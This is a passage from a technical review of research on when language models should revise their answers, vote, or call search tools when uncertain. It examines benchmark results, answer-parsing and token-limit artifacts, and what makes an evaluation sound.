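| Always ask again | 12,032 | 84.35% |

Revising only the doubtful answers was no more accurate than always asking again. It scored 0.32 points lower, a difference of about 38 questions. That gap is close to noise, since ten runs with different thresholds but the same number of second passes varied by 0.21 points, from 84.04% to 84.25%.

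The trigger skipped 39% of the second passes. On the questions it flagged, the second pass corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 right ones wrong, a net gain of 38 right answers per 100 questions. Asking the other 4,685 questions again gained less than one right answer per 100, so skipping them saves money, with little loss of accuracy, for a developer who pays for each call.

#### Why were the first answers so poor?

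The first-pass scores vary oddly between subjects. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 79.0% in chemistry and 77.3% in physics, but only 14.4% in history and 16.3% in law. Guessing among ten options would score about 10%. After the second pass, its scores were 74.5% in history and 66.3% in law.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the low scores, since the second pass added no information. Sun also reproduces earlier results in which Llama-3-70B, an older and much smaller model, got 56.9% in history and 39.9% in law. The problem is more likely in how the system obtained or read the first answers.

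The published uncertainty statistics support the same conclusion. For right answers, the mean entropy and the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct option, are both 0.844456, and their standard deviations match to six decimal places. When the correct option is the model's top choice, entropy and −ln p are equal only if the probability is divided evenly among some number of options, such as a half each for two or a third each for three. Even splits would also explain why 16 pairs of thresholds produced only three different rates of second passes.

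Real token probabilities almost never split evenly. The program may have counted the option letters in some part of the output and given each the same probability. It would then have had to break ties to get an initial answer, and where many letters tied, that answer would be close to a guess. This fits the results for history and law, where the trigger fired on 99% and 98% of the questions. Sun doesn't discuss the pattern, so the cause is uncertain, but the 23-point gain may come largely from correcting first answers that the program misread.

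The thresholds for the main result are also in doubt, because Sun gives two different pairs. One is 0.8 for entropy and 0.6 for the probability of the top option, and the other is 1.3 and 0.4. The second pair matches the main result, in which 61.1% of the questions were asked again. In the threshold tests, that figure was 76.3% in every run with a probability threshold of 0.6. The choice of thresholds hardly affects accuracy, which stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% in all 16 runs.

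#### Could a better first prompt have done the same?

Sun tried to rule this out by putting the second-pass instruction in the first prompt. The model had to discard its "last output", which didn't exist, and think step by step. Sun reports that the model scored lower with this prompt than on the ordinary first pass, but doesn't say by how much.

Sun concludes that the model needs a first attempt to work from, but an instruction about an attempt that never happened may simply confuse a model. A better test would ask for careful reasoning in the first prompt without mentioning an earlier answer. Another, which Sun suggests for future work, would leave the first answer out of the second prompt.

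#### Smaller gains from better starting points

The gains were much smaller when the initial answers were better. MMLU, in the last row, is the easier of the two benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Asked again | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | MMLU-Pro | 21.0% | 75.99% | 78.70% |
| Qwen3-30B | MMLU-Pro | 57.5% | 76.37% | 77.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU-Pro | 65.2% | 81.44% | 82.58% |
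| DeepSeek-v3.2 | MMLU | not reported | 91.13% | 91.18% |

On MMLU, the gain was seven questions out of 14,042. For Qwen3-30B, the signal barely separated right answers from wrong ones: 73% of the flagged answers were right, compared with about 80% of the rest. The trigger worked better on the Reasoner version of DeepSeek, which reasons at length before answering. Only 32% of its flagged answers were right at first, and the second pass raised that to 45%.

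These tests show that triggered revision can bring small gains over never revising. Sun didn't ask every question again, so we can't tell from them whether the trigger was better than always revising.

### Tests without an always-revise comparison

Several other studies have the same gap. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested a trigger on programs written by three small models. A probe estimated the model's uncertainty about each finished program. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system used random sampling to write new versions, up to five attempts, until one fell below it. If none did, the system returned the version with the lowest estimate. The model was retrying rather than revising, because it didn't see its earlier attempts.

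The table shows the share of programs that passed their tests on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that use real software libraries.

| Model | HumanEval, before → after | BigCodeBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% → 29% | 27.1% → 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81% → 77% | 29.7% → 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 61% → 58% | 18.1% → 23.9% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six tests, while the average time per problem rose to between 2.5 and 4.6 times the original. The HumanEval result is weak evidence because the test used only 31 problems, and two of the three models solved just one fewer than before. On BigCodeBench, which had 155 tasks, one model solved five fewer, another solved six fewer, and the third solved nine more.

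Rakasi and colleagues blame the probe, which they say couldn't identify the programs that would benefit from another attempt. The retries may also have been worse on average than the initial programs, because the model sampled tokens randomly instead of choosing the most probable one at each step. Regenerating every program would have helped to separate these explanations. The threshold may have hurt too, because the researchers chose it to maximise F1, which doesn't account for how often a new attempt repairs or damages a program.

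The system gained between 6 and 26 points when it kept trying until a program passed its tests. But the researchers seem to have used the same tests for scoring. If so, the gain is like the one in the 2023 experiments that used correct answers to decide when to stop.

Li, Wu and colleagues developed ConfTuner, which trains a model to state confidence levels that better match its accuracy. To test whether this helps with revision, they told Qwen2.5-7B to revise any answer with a stated confidence below 50% and repeat the others. With ConfTuner, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without the training, accuracy fell slightly on both.

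An overconfident model would leave many wrong answers unrevised at a fixed threshold of 50%. On HotpotQA, ConfTuner reduced the calibration error from 0.63 to 0.42, so the model's confidence was still far from accurate. Fewer than 30% of the HotpotQA answers were right at the start, so revising all of them might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found a larger benefit from a prompt to reconsider. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and studied how the models changed direction while solving problems. The models spontaneously switched approach in about 6.3% of solutions. These switches seldom improved accuracy, and they didn't become reliably helpful when the model was uncertain.

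The researchers then asked the questions again with an added cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", and compared the most uncertain fifth of the answers with the rest. They report that prompting the model to reconsider when entropy was high raised accuracy by 8.41 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The gains on crosswords and sliding-block puzzles were smaller. A model may therefore benefit from an outside prompt to reconsider even if its own changes of direction don't help.

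### Triggering revision during reasoning

A long solution can go wrong early, and waiting until the end to revise it wastes the computation done after the error. *Reflective Confidence* instead interrupts the solution when the model's recent confidence is low. At each token, the system calculates a confidence score from the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, then averages the scores over a sliding window of recent tokens. The average smooths out brief dips, so the trigger responds to longer stretches of uncertainty.

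To set the threshold, the system generates some warm-up solutions without interrupting them, records the lowest window average in each, and takes the 10th percentile of these minimums. With 16 warm-up solutions, the trigger fires when confidence falls lower than it did in all but one or two of them. This doesn't require correct answers, but it only identifies unusually low confidence, not whether a correction is likely to succeed.

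The experiment builds on DeepConf, an early-stopping method that discards a solution as probably wrong when its confidence falls below the threshold. Reflective Confidence instead tries to correct the solution. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary majority voting, using Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

| Method | Accuracy, 2 solutions | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy, 32 solutions | Tokens (millions) |
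|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 63.3% | 0.87 | 70.0% | 16.7 |
| Early stopping | 70.0% | 0.86 | 73.3% | 15.6 |
| Reflective Confidence | 80.0% | 0.89 | 83.3% | 18.0 |

With 32 solutions per problem, half of them warm-ups, Reflective Confidence used 15% more tokens than early stopping and 8% more than voting. It solved four more problems than voting. Even if it solved every problem that voting did plus those four, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight.

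In the version with two solutions, one was a warm-up, and its lowest confidence became the threshold for the other. Two solutions to the same problem are equally likely to have the lower minimum, so the trigger should fire about half the time. This rule is much less selective than the one used with 16 warm-ups.

The researchers also tested a version that went back to the last sentence and continued from there without any critique. It scored 76.7%, compared with 83.3% for the full method. Of the interrupted solutions, 35.4% reached the right answer without a critique, compared with 65.8% with one. Asking for a critique seems to have helped, but final accuracy differed by only two problems. The researchers didn't test a version that makes the model critique every solution, or one that interrupts solutions at random, so the experiment can't show that low confidence is a good time to interrupt.

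### Would voting be a better use of the computation?

Researchers directly compared only one of these methods, Reflective Confidence, with voting at a similar level of compute. Zhang, Sun, Rakasi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues didn't test voting. This omission is serious because voting did much better than untriggered revision in the 2023 experiments on GSM8K.

Sun argues that voting takes too many calls, at five to ten per question compared with an average of 1.61 for the trigger. But a system can limit voting to doubtful questions. Sun's 7,347 extra calls would be enough for two more answers to each of the 3,673 most doubtful questions, about 31% of the total, and the system could then take a majority vote over the three answers. Comparing the results with Sun's would show whether the second pass works better than sampling more answers with the same number of calls.

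Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied this kind of triggered voting in small models. Their trigger used signals from the first answer to skip 45% to 99% of the votes, which cut computation by 36% to 79% compared with always voting. They also calculated that a perfect trigger, with votes over five answers, would be more accurate than always voting in all 12 of their tests and use less than a third of the computation. So voting, like revision, can turn right answers into wrong ones, and a trigger may help with both.

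Voting has a clear limit. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes it using the vote margin for a question:

margin = p(right answer) − p(most common wrong answer)

More samples make the vote more likely to be right if the margin is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote is then right 64.8% of the time with three samples and 68.3% with five. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35.2% and 31.7%. Revision could in principle do better than voting when the margin is negative, because the model can check its earlier answer for faults. But the model has to recognise the fault, and the trigger has to fire on an answer that the model gives consistently.

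Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested how much a model gains from extra computation after a majority vote. They used three open reasoning models and 150 competition mathematics problems. Each model first generated 16 answers per problem, and choosing the most common one gave an average accuracy of 78.4%. The model then generated eight more answers, and the original choice was replaced only if at least five of the eight agreed on a different answer.

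The extra answers rarely changed the result, and never did when the researchers required seven of the eight to agree. They usually confirmed the vote, and when the vote was wrong, they mostly didn't agree on any answer. The right answer was among the original 16 in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong, so choosing more carefully among those answers couldn't have fixed the rest. The model wrote the extra answers from scratch, so this doesn't test whether showing it its earlier answer would have helped.

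Having the model write programs to solve the problems worked better than more reasoning. When at least six of eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and damaged none. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that in code generation, most of the gain over restarting with the same token budget came from feedback from running the code. Uncertainty helped a little by showing where to resume.

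Ma and Zhang also had a second model provide the eight extra answers. A stronger helper sometimes improved the result, but the combined system is better compared with a vote over the helper's eight answers alone, which doesn't require the first 16. For the weakest of the three models, this vote scored higher than the combined system at every agreement threshold. A developer with access to a stronger model may do better to use it from the start than to have it correct a weaker one.

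## How much of a measured gain is a real change of answer?

Some of the largest gains in Zhang and Sun's experiments may have come from initial answers that were incomplete or that the scoring program couldn't read. The program has to find the final answer in the model's free text before comparing it with the correct one, and it marks the reply wrong if it finds none. A second turn gives the model another chance to write an answer the program can find, so accuracy can rise even if the model never changes its answer.

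### How a program reads an answer

For school mathematics problems, the prompt usually includes an instruction to put the final answer after a fixed marker, and the program searches for a number there. Suppose the problem is to find how many pencils remain when someone has 12 boxes of 6 and gives away 15.

| | Text | Answer found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | "12 × 6 = 72 pencils. Giving away 15 leaves" (token limit reached) | none | wrong |
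| Revision | "The reasoning holds. Final answer: 57" | 57 | right |

When an initial response runs out of tokens and the revision gives the right answer, the result is usually counted as a repair, although the model had no mistake to correct. The program also counts a right initial answer as damaged if the revision runs out of tokens.

Changing the token limit alone can shift measured accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 GSM8K problems and changed only the limit. At 256 tokens, 59.2% of replies hit the limit and accuracy was 51.6%. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% hit it and accuracy was 93.2%. Zhang's run with OLMo-3-7B also used a 256-token limit.

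The rule for extracting an answer from a reply also affects measured accuracy. Verma scored the same set of GSM8K replies at 90.4% by taking the last number in each reply and at 87.9% by taking the number after the marker. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.6%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. On MMLU, a Qwen3 model scored 77.2% when the program read the letter the model wrote, but 21.1%, which is worse than guessing, when the program compared the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply. Such a mismatch could produce first-pass scores as low as those Sun reported in history and law.

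Answer-parsing errors can lower the measured scores of strong models too. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, found that better parsing raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

### Splitting the change in accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent effect of revision comes from formatting. They tested Gemma-4-12B and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters in 29 combinations of model and task, four of which varied only the review prompt. Each model reasoned step by step, answered, and then reviewed its answer in up to two rounds.

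They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = changed answers + recovered formats − lost formats

- *Changed answers* covers questions where the program could read both answers. It is the number that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong.
- *Recovered formats* counts questions with an unreadable initial answer and a right final one.
- *Lost formats* counts questions with a right initial answer and an unreadable final one.

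Each count is divided by the total number of questions. If neither answer is readable, the question counts as wrong both times and adds nothing to the gain, so the three parts sum exactly to the total gain.

The table shows some of the results in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions with several options.

| Model and task | Total change | Changed answers | Recovered formats | Lost formats |
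|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-12B, MMLU | +4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | −4.0 | −4.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TriviaQA | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Qwen3.5-9B answered 58 more of 400 MMLU questions correctly after revision. A net three of those came from changing a readable answer, and the other 55 came from replacing initial answers that the program couldn't read. The 2B model's result is more misleading, because its score rose by eight points even though revision made its readable answers worse.

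In 12 of the 29 combinations, at least 5% of the initial answers were unreadable. Across these 12, the effect of formatting was larger than the effect of changed answers by a median of 5.5 points.

The split is arithmetically exact, but it doesn't show what caused each change. The program can compare two answers only if it can read both, and the questions where it can are probably easier or have shorter solutions. The model might change its answers more often on the other questions.

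### The same models with different prompts

Chen and colleagues found the problem because their first prompts produced many unreadable replies. The prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder, which the models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The review prompt also invited a full new solution, which often exceeded the token limit. The researchers then replaced the placeholder with an example, asked for a short review and raised the token limits.

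The total effect of revision changed sign between the two sets of prompts in four of the eight combinations run with both. The figures for changed answers are the total effects minus the format effects.

| Model and task | Total, old prompts | Changed answers, old prompts | Total, new prompts | Changed answers, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | +1.3 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
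| Qwen3.5-4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | −5.3 | +0.4 | +8.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | +4.4 | −4.0 | −4.7 |

With the old prompts, the token limit mostly made revisions unreadable, so revision seemed harmful. Revision seemed helpful with the new prompts because most of the remaining unreadable replies were initial answers. In both GSM8K rows, the effect of changed answers stayed nearly the same.

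Chen and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the swing came from formatting, but this doesn't hold for every combination. On ARC, the 0.8B model's result reversed because of changed answers. The old program often misread letters on ARC, so that figure may be wrong. On GSM8K, the 2B model lost 21.3 points with the old prompts, about nine of them from changed answers.

### Forcing an answer from the same text

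When an initial answer is unreadable and the revision is right, the model may still have corrected a real mistake. Chen and colleagues tested this with *constrained decoding*, which limits the tokens a model can choose from. They kept the text of each initial answer and revision, added a short phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):", and let the model choose only among the option letters. For GSM8K, it could choose only digits and number punctuation. This made every answer readable without letting the model reason further.

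For Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, the total gain was 14.5 points, of which 0.7 came from changed answers. If the other 13.8 points came only from formatting, they should disappear when answers are forced. Forcing answers removed 9.2 of them (67%), leaving a total gain of 5.3 points.

The median was 71% for combinations in which at least 8% of the initial answers were unreadable. Chen and colleagues count eight of these, but their table lists six, with results from 55% to 85%. The gap closed completely in two ARC results, but these had fewer unreadable answers.

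On MMLU, gains of 4.8 points for the 4B model and 5.3 for the 9B model remained after forced answers were used. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. Revision may have improved some answers that were unreadable at first, or forcing an answer may have changed the model's choice. The first explanation is plausible if the token limit cut off the model's reasoning. A forced letter would then be partly a guess, while the model could finish reasoning during revision. That would be a real improvement, but a higher token limit on the initial answer might also have produced it.

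In an earlier test, researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" to unreadable initial answers and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. For Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, this produced the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with about 19% for full revision. But on MMLU, full revision did better, at 56% against 41%. This test is weaker evidence than constrained decoding because it used the old prompts and the researchers adjusted the reading program after seeing some of its failures.

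Reply limits can also affect real changes of answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, avoided unreadable answers by taking the most probable option after each reply. Qwen3-4B answered 1,000 MMLU questions and was then told that its answer seemed wrong and asked whether it was sure. With replies of up to 96 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. With up to 1,024 tokens, it rose by 5.7 points. The longer limit raised the repair rate from 12.3% to 43.2%, but the damage rate only from 8.4% to 13.6%.

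Formatting can't explain this gain, but the initial answers in Lee's experiment contained no reasoning, so the long reply was the model's first chance to work through the question. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models had already reasoned before their first answer, and the larger ones rarely changed it.

### If-or-Else prompting

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, argue that revision fails when the prompt makes a model criticise itself too much. They also argue that a model can judge its confidence in an answer, and that a good prompt should use this judgement. In their *If-or-Else (IoE)* prompt, they tell the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and to update it otherwise. If the new answer differs from the first, they use a second prompt to ask the model to check both and give the best one. The model's own judgement of its confidence therefore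 triggers revision, without a score or threshold.

In the first test of the idea, GPT-3.5 answered each of 100 GSM8K questions ten times, and consistent answers were treated as confident. A prompt that told the model to find problems lowered accuracy on the 87 confident questions from 82.8% to 77.4%, but raised it on the other 13 from 27.7% to 39.2%. Revising only those 13 gave an overall accuracy of 77.1%, better than never revising (75.6%) or always revising (72.4%), though the gain over never revising comes from just 13 questions. A system that has ten answers to each question could also take a majority vote.

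The full test of IoE covered five text tasks. These are the GSM8K results and the averages over all five, in percent:

| Model | GSM8K, initial | With IoE | With IoE and second prompt | Average, initial | Average, with both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023 version) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023 version) | 80.1 | 80.9 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
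| Mistral-Medium | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 74.8 | 75.3 |

Li and colleagues observed that gains tended to shrink as models became more capable. Prompting the models to find problems lowered the average for all four.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on 400 GSM8K questions, using the prompts from the published code. Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8% to 81.5% after the first prompt and stayed there after the second. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5% to 85.5% after the first prompt, then recovered to 88.2% after the second. Changed answers added nothing to the smaller model's score and half a point to the larger model's. The small overall losses came from formatting. IoE requires the final answer to be between pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, so the program sometimes couldn't find the answer.

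This rerun doesn't refute the original result. OpenAI withdrew the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so nobody can repeat the test on the model with the largest gain. The Qwen models may respond differently to the prompt, and their usual way of answering didn't fit the required format. They also started with higher scores than that version of GPT-3.5, which left fewer errors to fix. A gain of 1.1 points, which is what IoE gave GPT-4, would amount to four or five questions out of 400, too few to detect reliably. The prompt wording also differed slightly, since the published code says "confident" where the paper says "very confident". In a test by Li and colleagues, that change lowered the score with IoE from 77.1% to 76.4%.

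The rerun shows that the gain doesn't automatically carry over to newer models. It doesn't show how much of the original gain came from changed answers, because accuracy rises both when a revision corrects a wrong answer and when it puts an already correct answer into a format the scorer can read.

### Why triggers had little to work with

Counting recovered formats as repairs inflates the repair rate in the net-gain formula, which can make a trigger look far more useful than it is. In two tests with small models, this lowered the calibration floor (the AUROC a signal needs for a gain of one point) to about 0.002, a level any signal would pass. Chen and colleagues therefore recalculated the floor using only questions with two readable answers.

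The 0.8B and 2B models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, and the changes did more harm than good in five of six tests. A perfect trigger would have blocked the harmful changes, and on MMLU it would have put the 0.8B model 5.5 points above the better fixed policy. But the model's best doubt signal had an AUROC of 0.52, below the floor of 0.78. The best signal fell below the floor in all six tests with small models, even though the researchers picked it from five candidates for each test after seeing the results.

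Outside TriviaQA and programming, the larger models changed at most 3.1% of their readable answers, so a trigger had almost no changes to select. On most tasks, even a perfect trigger would have scored less than a point above the better fixed policy.

The difference between the small and larger models was consistent across the three tasks that both groups were tested on. However, the comparison includes only two small and two larger Qwen models, so it doesn't establish a general effect of size.

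TriviaQA was the main exception. Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.0 points there from changed answers, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.7. Gemma 3 also gained in the trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. Short factual answers may benefit from revision more often than worked solutions do.

It was also the only task where a trigger looked promising. The 9B model's best signal had an AUROC of 0.767, above the floor of 0.710, and a perfect trigger would have added 2.6 points. The researchers then tested a trigger on held-out questions, using a signal they had chosen in advance. The trigger beat the better fixed policy by 0.5 points, or one question out of 200, and did no better than one that fired equally often at random.

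### Do the results hold for much larger models?

Chen and colleagues also tested Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision raised their scores by 8.0 to 27.5 points in five tests, but changed answers contributed nothing on net to the gain in any of the five. They suggest that the influence of formatting may grow with model size.

The evidence for this is thin. Between 22% and 49% of the initial answers were unreadable, and the researchers' own rule was to exclude any test where 25% or more were unreadable, which applied to four of the five tests. The comparison of readable answers covered only 51% to 74% of the questions, and the missing ones may be those where the models most needed to reconsider. The researchers ran no test with constrained decoding. The free service that provided Hy3 withdrew it during the experiment, so Hy3 has results for only 153 MMLU questions and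 none for MATH. Neither model's service gave token probabilities, so the researchers couldn't test any triggers.

Long replies combined with a low token limit would produce the same pattern. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found the opposite trend on MMLU, where the smallest model gave unreadable answers 12.4% of the time and the largest 5.4%.

### Checks for a sound evaluation

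These results suggest several checks for any study that claims revision, with or without a trigger, improves answers:

1. Let both replies finish. Verma recommends raising the token limit on a separate set of questions until almost no replies reach it and accuracy stops rising. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a rise from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of unreadable answers from 9.8% to 3.3%.
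2. Publish the rule for reading answers and test it on replies that a person has checked. *CleanScore* (2026) recommends checking the format before scoring. The rule should also accept equivalent forms of an answer. When Chen and colleagues regraded MATH with algebra software, 92 of Qwen3.5-4B's 326 readable results went from wrong to right, although the effect of changed answers stayed the same.
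3. State which answer counts after a revision. Zhang's program scored Olmo-3.1-32B at 48.6% on GSM8K when it followed the model's decisions to keep or change its answers. When it scored the answers written in the revisions directly, the result was 26.8%.
4. Count unreadable answers separately, before and after revision. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats an unfinished reply as a third outcome, neither right nor wrong.
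5. Split the change in accuracy into changed answers, recovered formats and lost formats. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly separates improvements by whether the program could read the first answer.
6. If many initial answers are unreadable, force an answer from the existing text, or ask only for the final answer. If that recovers most of the gain, a deployed system can do the same and skip the full revision.
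7. Give the initial answer as good a prompt as the revision, and compare the result with majority voting at the same cost.
8. For a trigger, choose the signal and threshold before scoring the test questions. Then compare it with never revising, always revising and a trigger that fires at random equally often.

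## Does searching or calling a tool when in doubt help?

Asking a model to reconsider gives it no new information. A search engine can supply a fact the model never learned, and a calculator can do arithmetic that the model can't do reliably. A system can search or call a tool when the model is in doubt, instead of asking it to revise. The formula for the net gain stays the same, except that r is now the share of wrong answers the tool corrects and d is the share of right answers it makes wrong.

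In the earlier example, a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, and a trigger catches 70% of its errors with a false alarm rate of 20%. If searching corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, always searching adds 40 right answers, while searching only when triggered adds 68 and skips 700 searches. If searching spoils only 2% of right answers, always searching adds 104 and searching only when triggered adds about 81, which is about one fewer right answer for every 30 searches skipped.

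Searches do damage when they return irrelevant or misleading text that the model follows instead of what it already knew. They also cost money and time. Let p be the probability that the initial answer is right, and k the cost of a call as a fraction of what a right answer is worth. A call is worthwhile when:

(1 − p)r − pd > k, or p < (r − k) / (r + d)

If searching corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, and there is no penalty for each search, the system should search whenever the probability that its first answer is right is below 86%. If each search carries a penalty of one twentieth of the value of a right answer, the threshold drops to 79%.

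### Searching in the middle of an answer

An early method, FLARE, applies a threshold to each sentence as the model writes. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tested it with a GPT-3.5 model. It works as follows:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without looking at any retrieved documents.
2. If every token in the draft has a probability at or above the threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
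3. Otherwise, the system turns the draft into a search query. It either removes the low-probability words or has a model write a question about them.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the search results in view, then moves on to the next one.

Removing the doubtful words from the search query matters because they may be wrong. If the draft says that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for the whole sentence may return pages about the wrong university.

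The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on two datasets, with at most 500 questions from each. Questions in 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

| Policy | 2WikiMultihopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 28.2 | 72.9 |
| Search once, using the question | 39.4 | 68.6 |
| Search before every sentence, using the previous one | 39.0 | 71.0 |
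| FLARE | 51.0 | 77.3 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the gain came mainly from better queries. Searching before every sentence with the complete draft as the query scored 48.8%, and removing the words the model was unsure of from the query raised the score to 51.0%. When Jiang and colleagues varied the threshold, accuracy levelled off once more than 60% of sentences triggered a search. Skipping the remaining searches saved calls but did not make the answers more accurate.

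On StrategyQA, by contrast, searching can hurt. A single search lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and FLARE's accuracy fell once more than half the sentences triggered a search, so the threshold did protect accuracy on this task. FLARE brought no significant gain on two other tasks, knowledge-based dialogue and long answers to open-ended questions.

### Answering first, then calling a tool

In *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2024) applied the same idea to agents, systems that let a model take actions such as searching. Their agent first answers without tools. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it starts a loop called ReAct, in which it reasons, searches Wikipedia or Google, reads the result and repeats until it has an answer. It then checks the new answer against the same threshold. If the agent is still uncertain, one version asks a person.

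The researchers gave the model about 500 training questions and kept the ones it answered correctly. In the main version, they set the threshold so that 90% of these answers had uncertainty below it. This fixes the false alarm rate, the share of correct answers that set off the trigger, at about 10% on similar questions. This method doesn't account for how many wrong answers the trigger catches or how many of those a search can correct.

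The next table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent, with the total number of tool calls in brackets. The questions included 500 from HotpotQA, 229 from StrategyQA and 570 from MMLU. In both policies that use tools, if the search loop ended without an answer, the agent returned one produced without tools.

| Policy | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never call a tool | 34.8 (0) | 57.6 (0) | 69.0 (0) |
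| Always start the search loop | 35.4 (2,114) | 61.6 (709) | 59.8 (1,824) |
| Start it when uncertain | 39.2 (403) | 66.4 (134) | 71.4 (662) |
| Majority vote over nine answers | 39.4 (0) | 58.5 (0) | 70.0 (0) |

Searching only when the model was uncertain beat both always searching and never searching on all three tasks, and it made 64% to 81% fewer calls than always searching. Searching on randomly chosen questions would on average score between those two policies, so the uncertainty signal did help identify which questions to search on. But a majority vote did just as well on HotpotQA without any tool calls.

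Always searching lowered the MMLU score by nine points, but the search results may not have caused the drop. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, without any tools, lowered its MMLU score from 69.0% to 49.1%. The search loop also asks for reasoning, so searching only when the model was uncertain may have helped partly by avoiding a prompt that didn't suit the task.

The signal used on HotpotQA also has a flaw. Han and colleagues divide each token's probability by the sum over all the tokens in the answer, then compute the entropy of the results. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and an answer with two tokens at 0.2 both become 0.5 and 0.5, so both get an entropy of 0.69, although the model is far more confident in the first. The maximum entropy also rises with the number of tokens, so the signal may largely reflect the length of the answer. On the other two tasks, where answers are a single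 token, the researchers avoided the problem by using that token's probability directly. A version that measured disagreement among samples also avoids it, and scored 41.3% on HotpotQA, but made 1,183 tool calls.

Another version of the agent used the model's stated confidence to decide when to call the tool. With a threshold of 0.1, it scored 37.2% on HotpotQA after only 29 tool calls. The search loop normally made about four calls per question, so these calls probably covered about seven questions. That is too few to explain a gain of 12 right answers over never calling, and most of the gain probably came from the different prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent made 1,109 calls and its score fell to 34.4%.

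### Do elaborate search policies do better?

Later methods added trained classifiers, repeated searches and comparisons between languages or models. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight of these methods with 27 simple uncertainty measures, using Llama-3.1-8B, a keyword search of Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets.

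The table compares the fixed policies with a simple measure, *maximum entropy*, and an elaborate method, DRAGIN. Maximum entropy is the highest entropy at any token of the initial answer. DRAGIN resembles FLARE but uses the model's attention weights to write its queries. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that contained the correct answer, with the average number of searches per question in brackets.

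| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Maximum entropy | DRAGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 (0.73) | 48.0 (2.24) |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.2 (1.00) | 29.8 (2.14) |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 65.0 (0.22) | 66.6 (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 (0.95) | 45.6 (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 (0.99) | 43.0 (2.56) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 (1.00) | 13.4 (3.15) |

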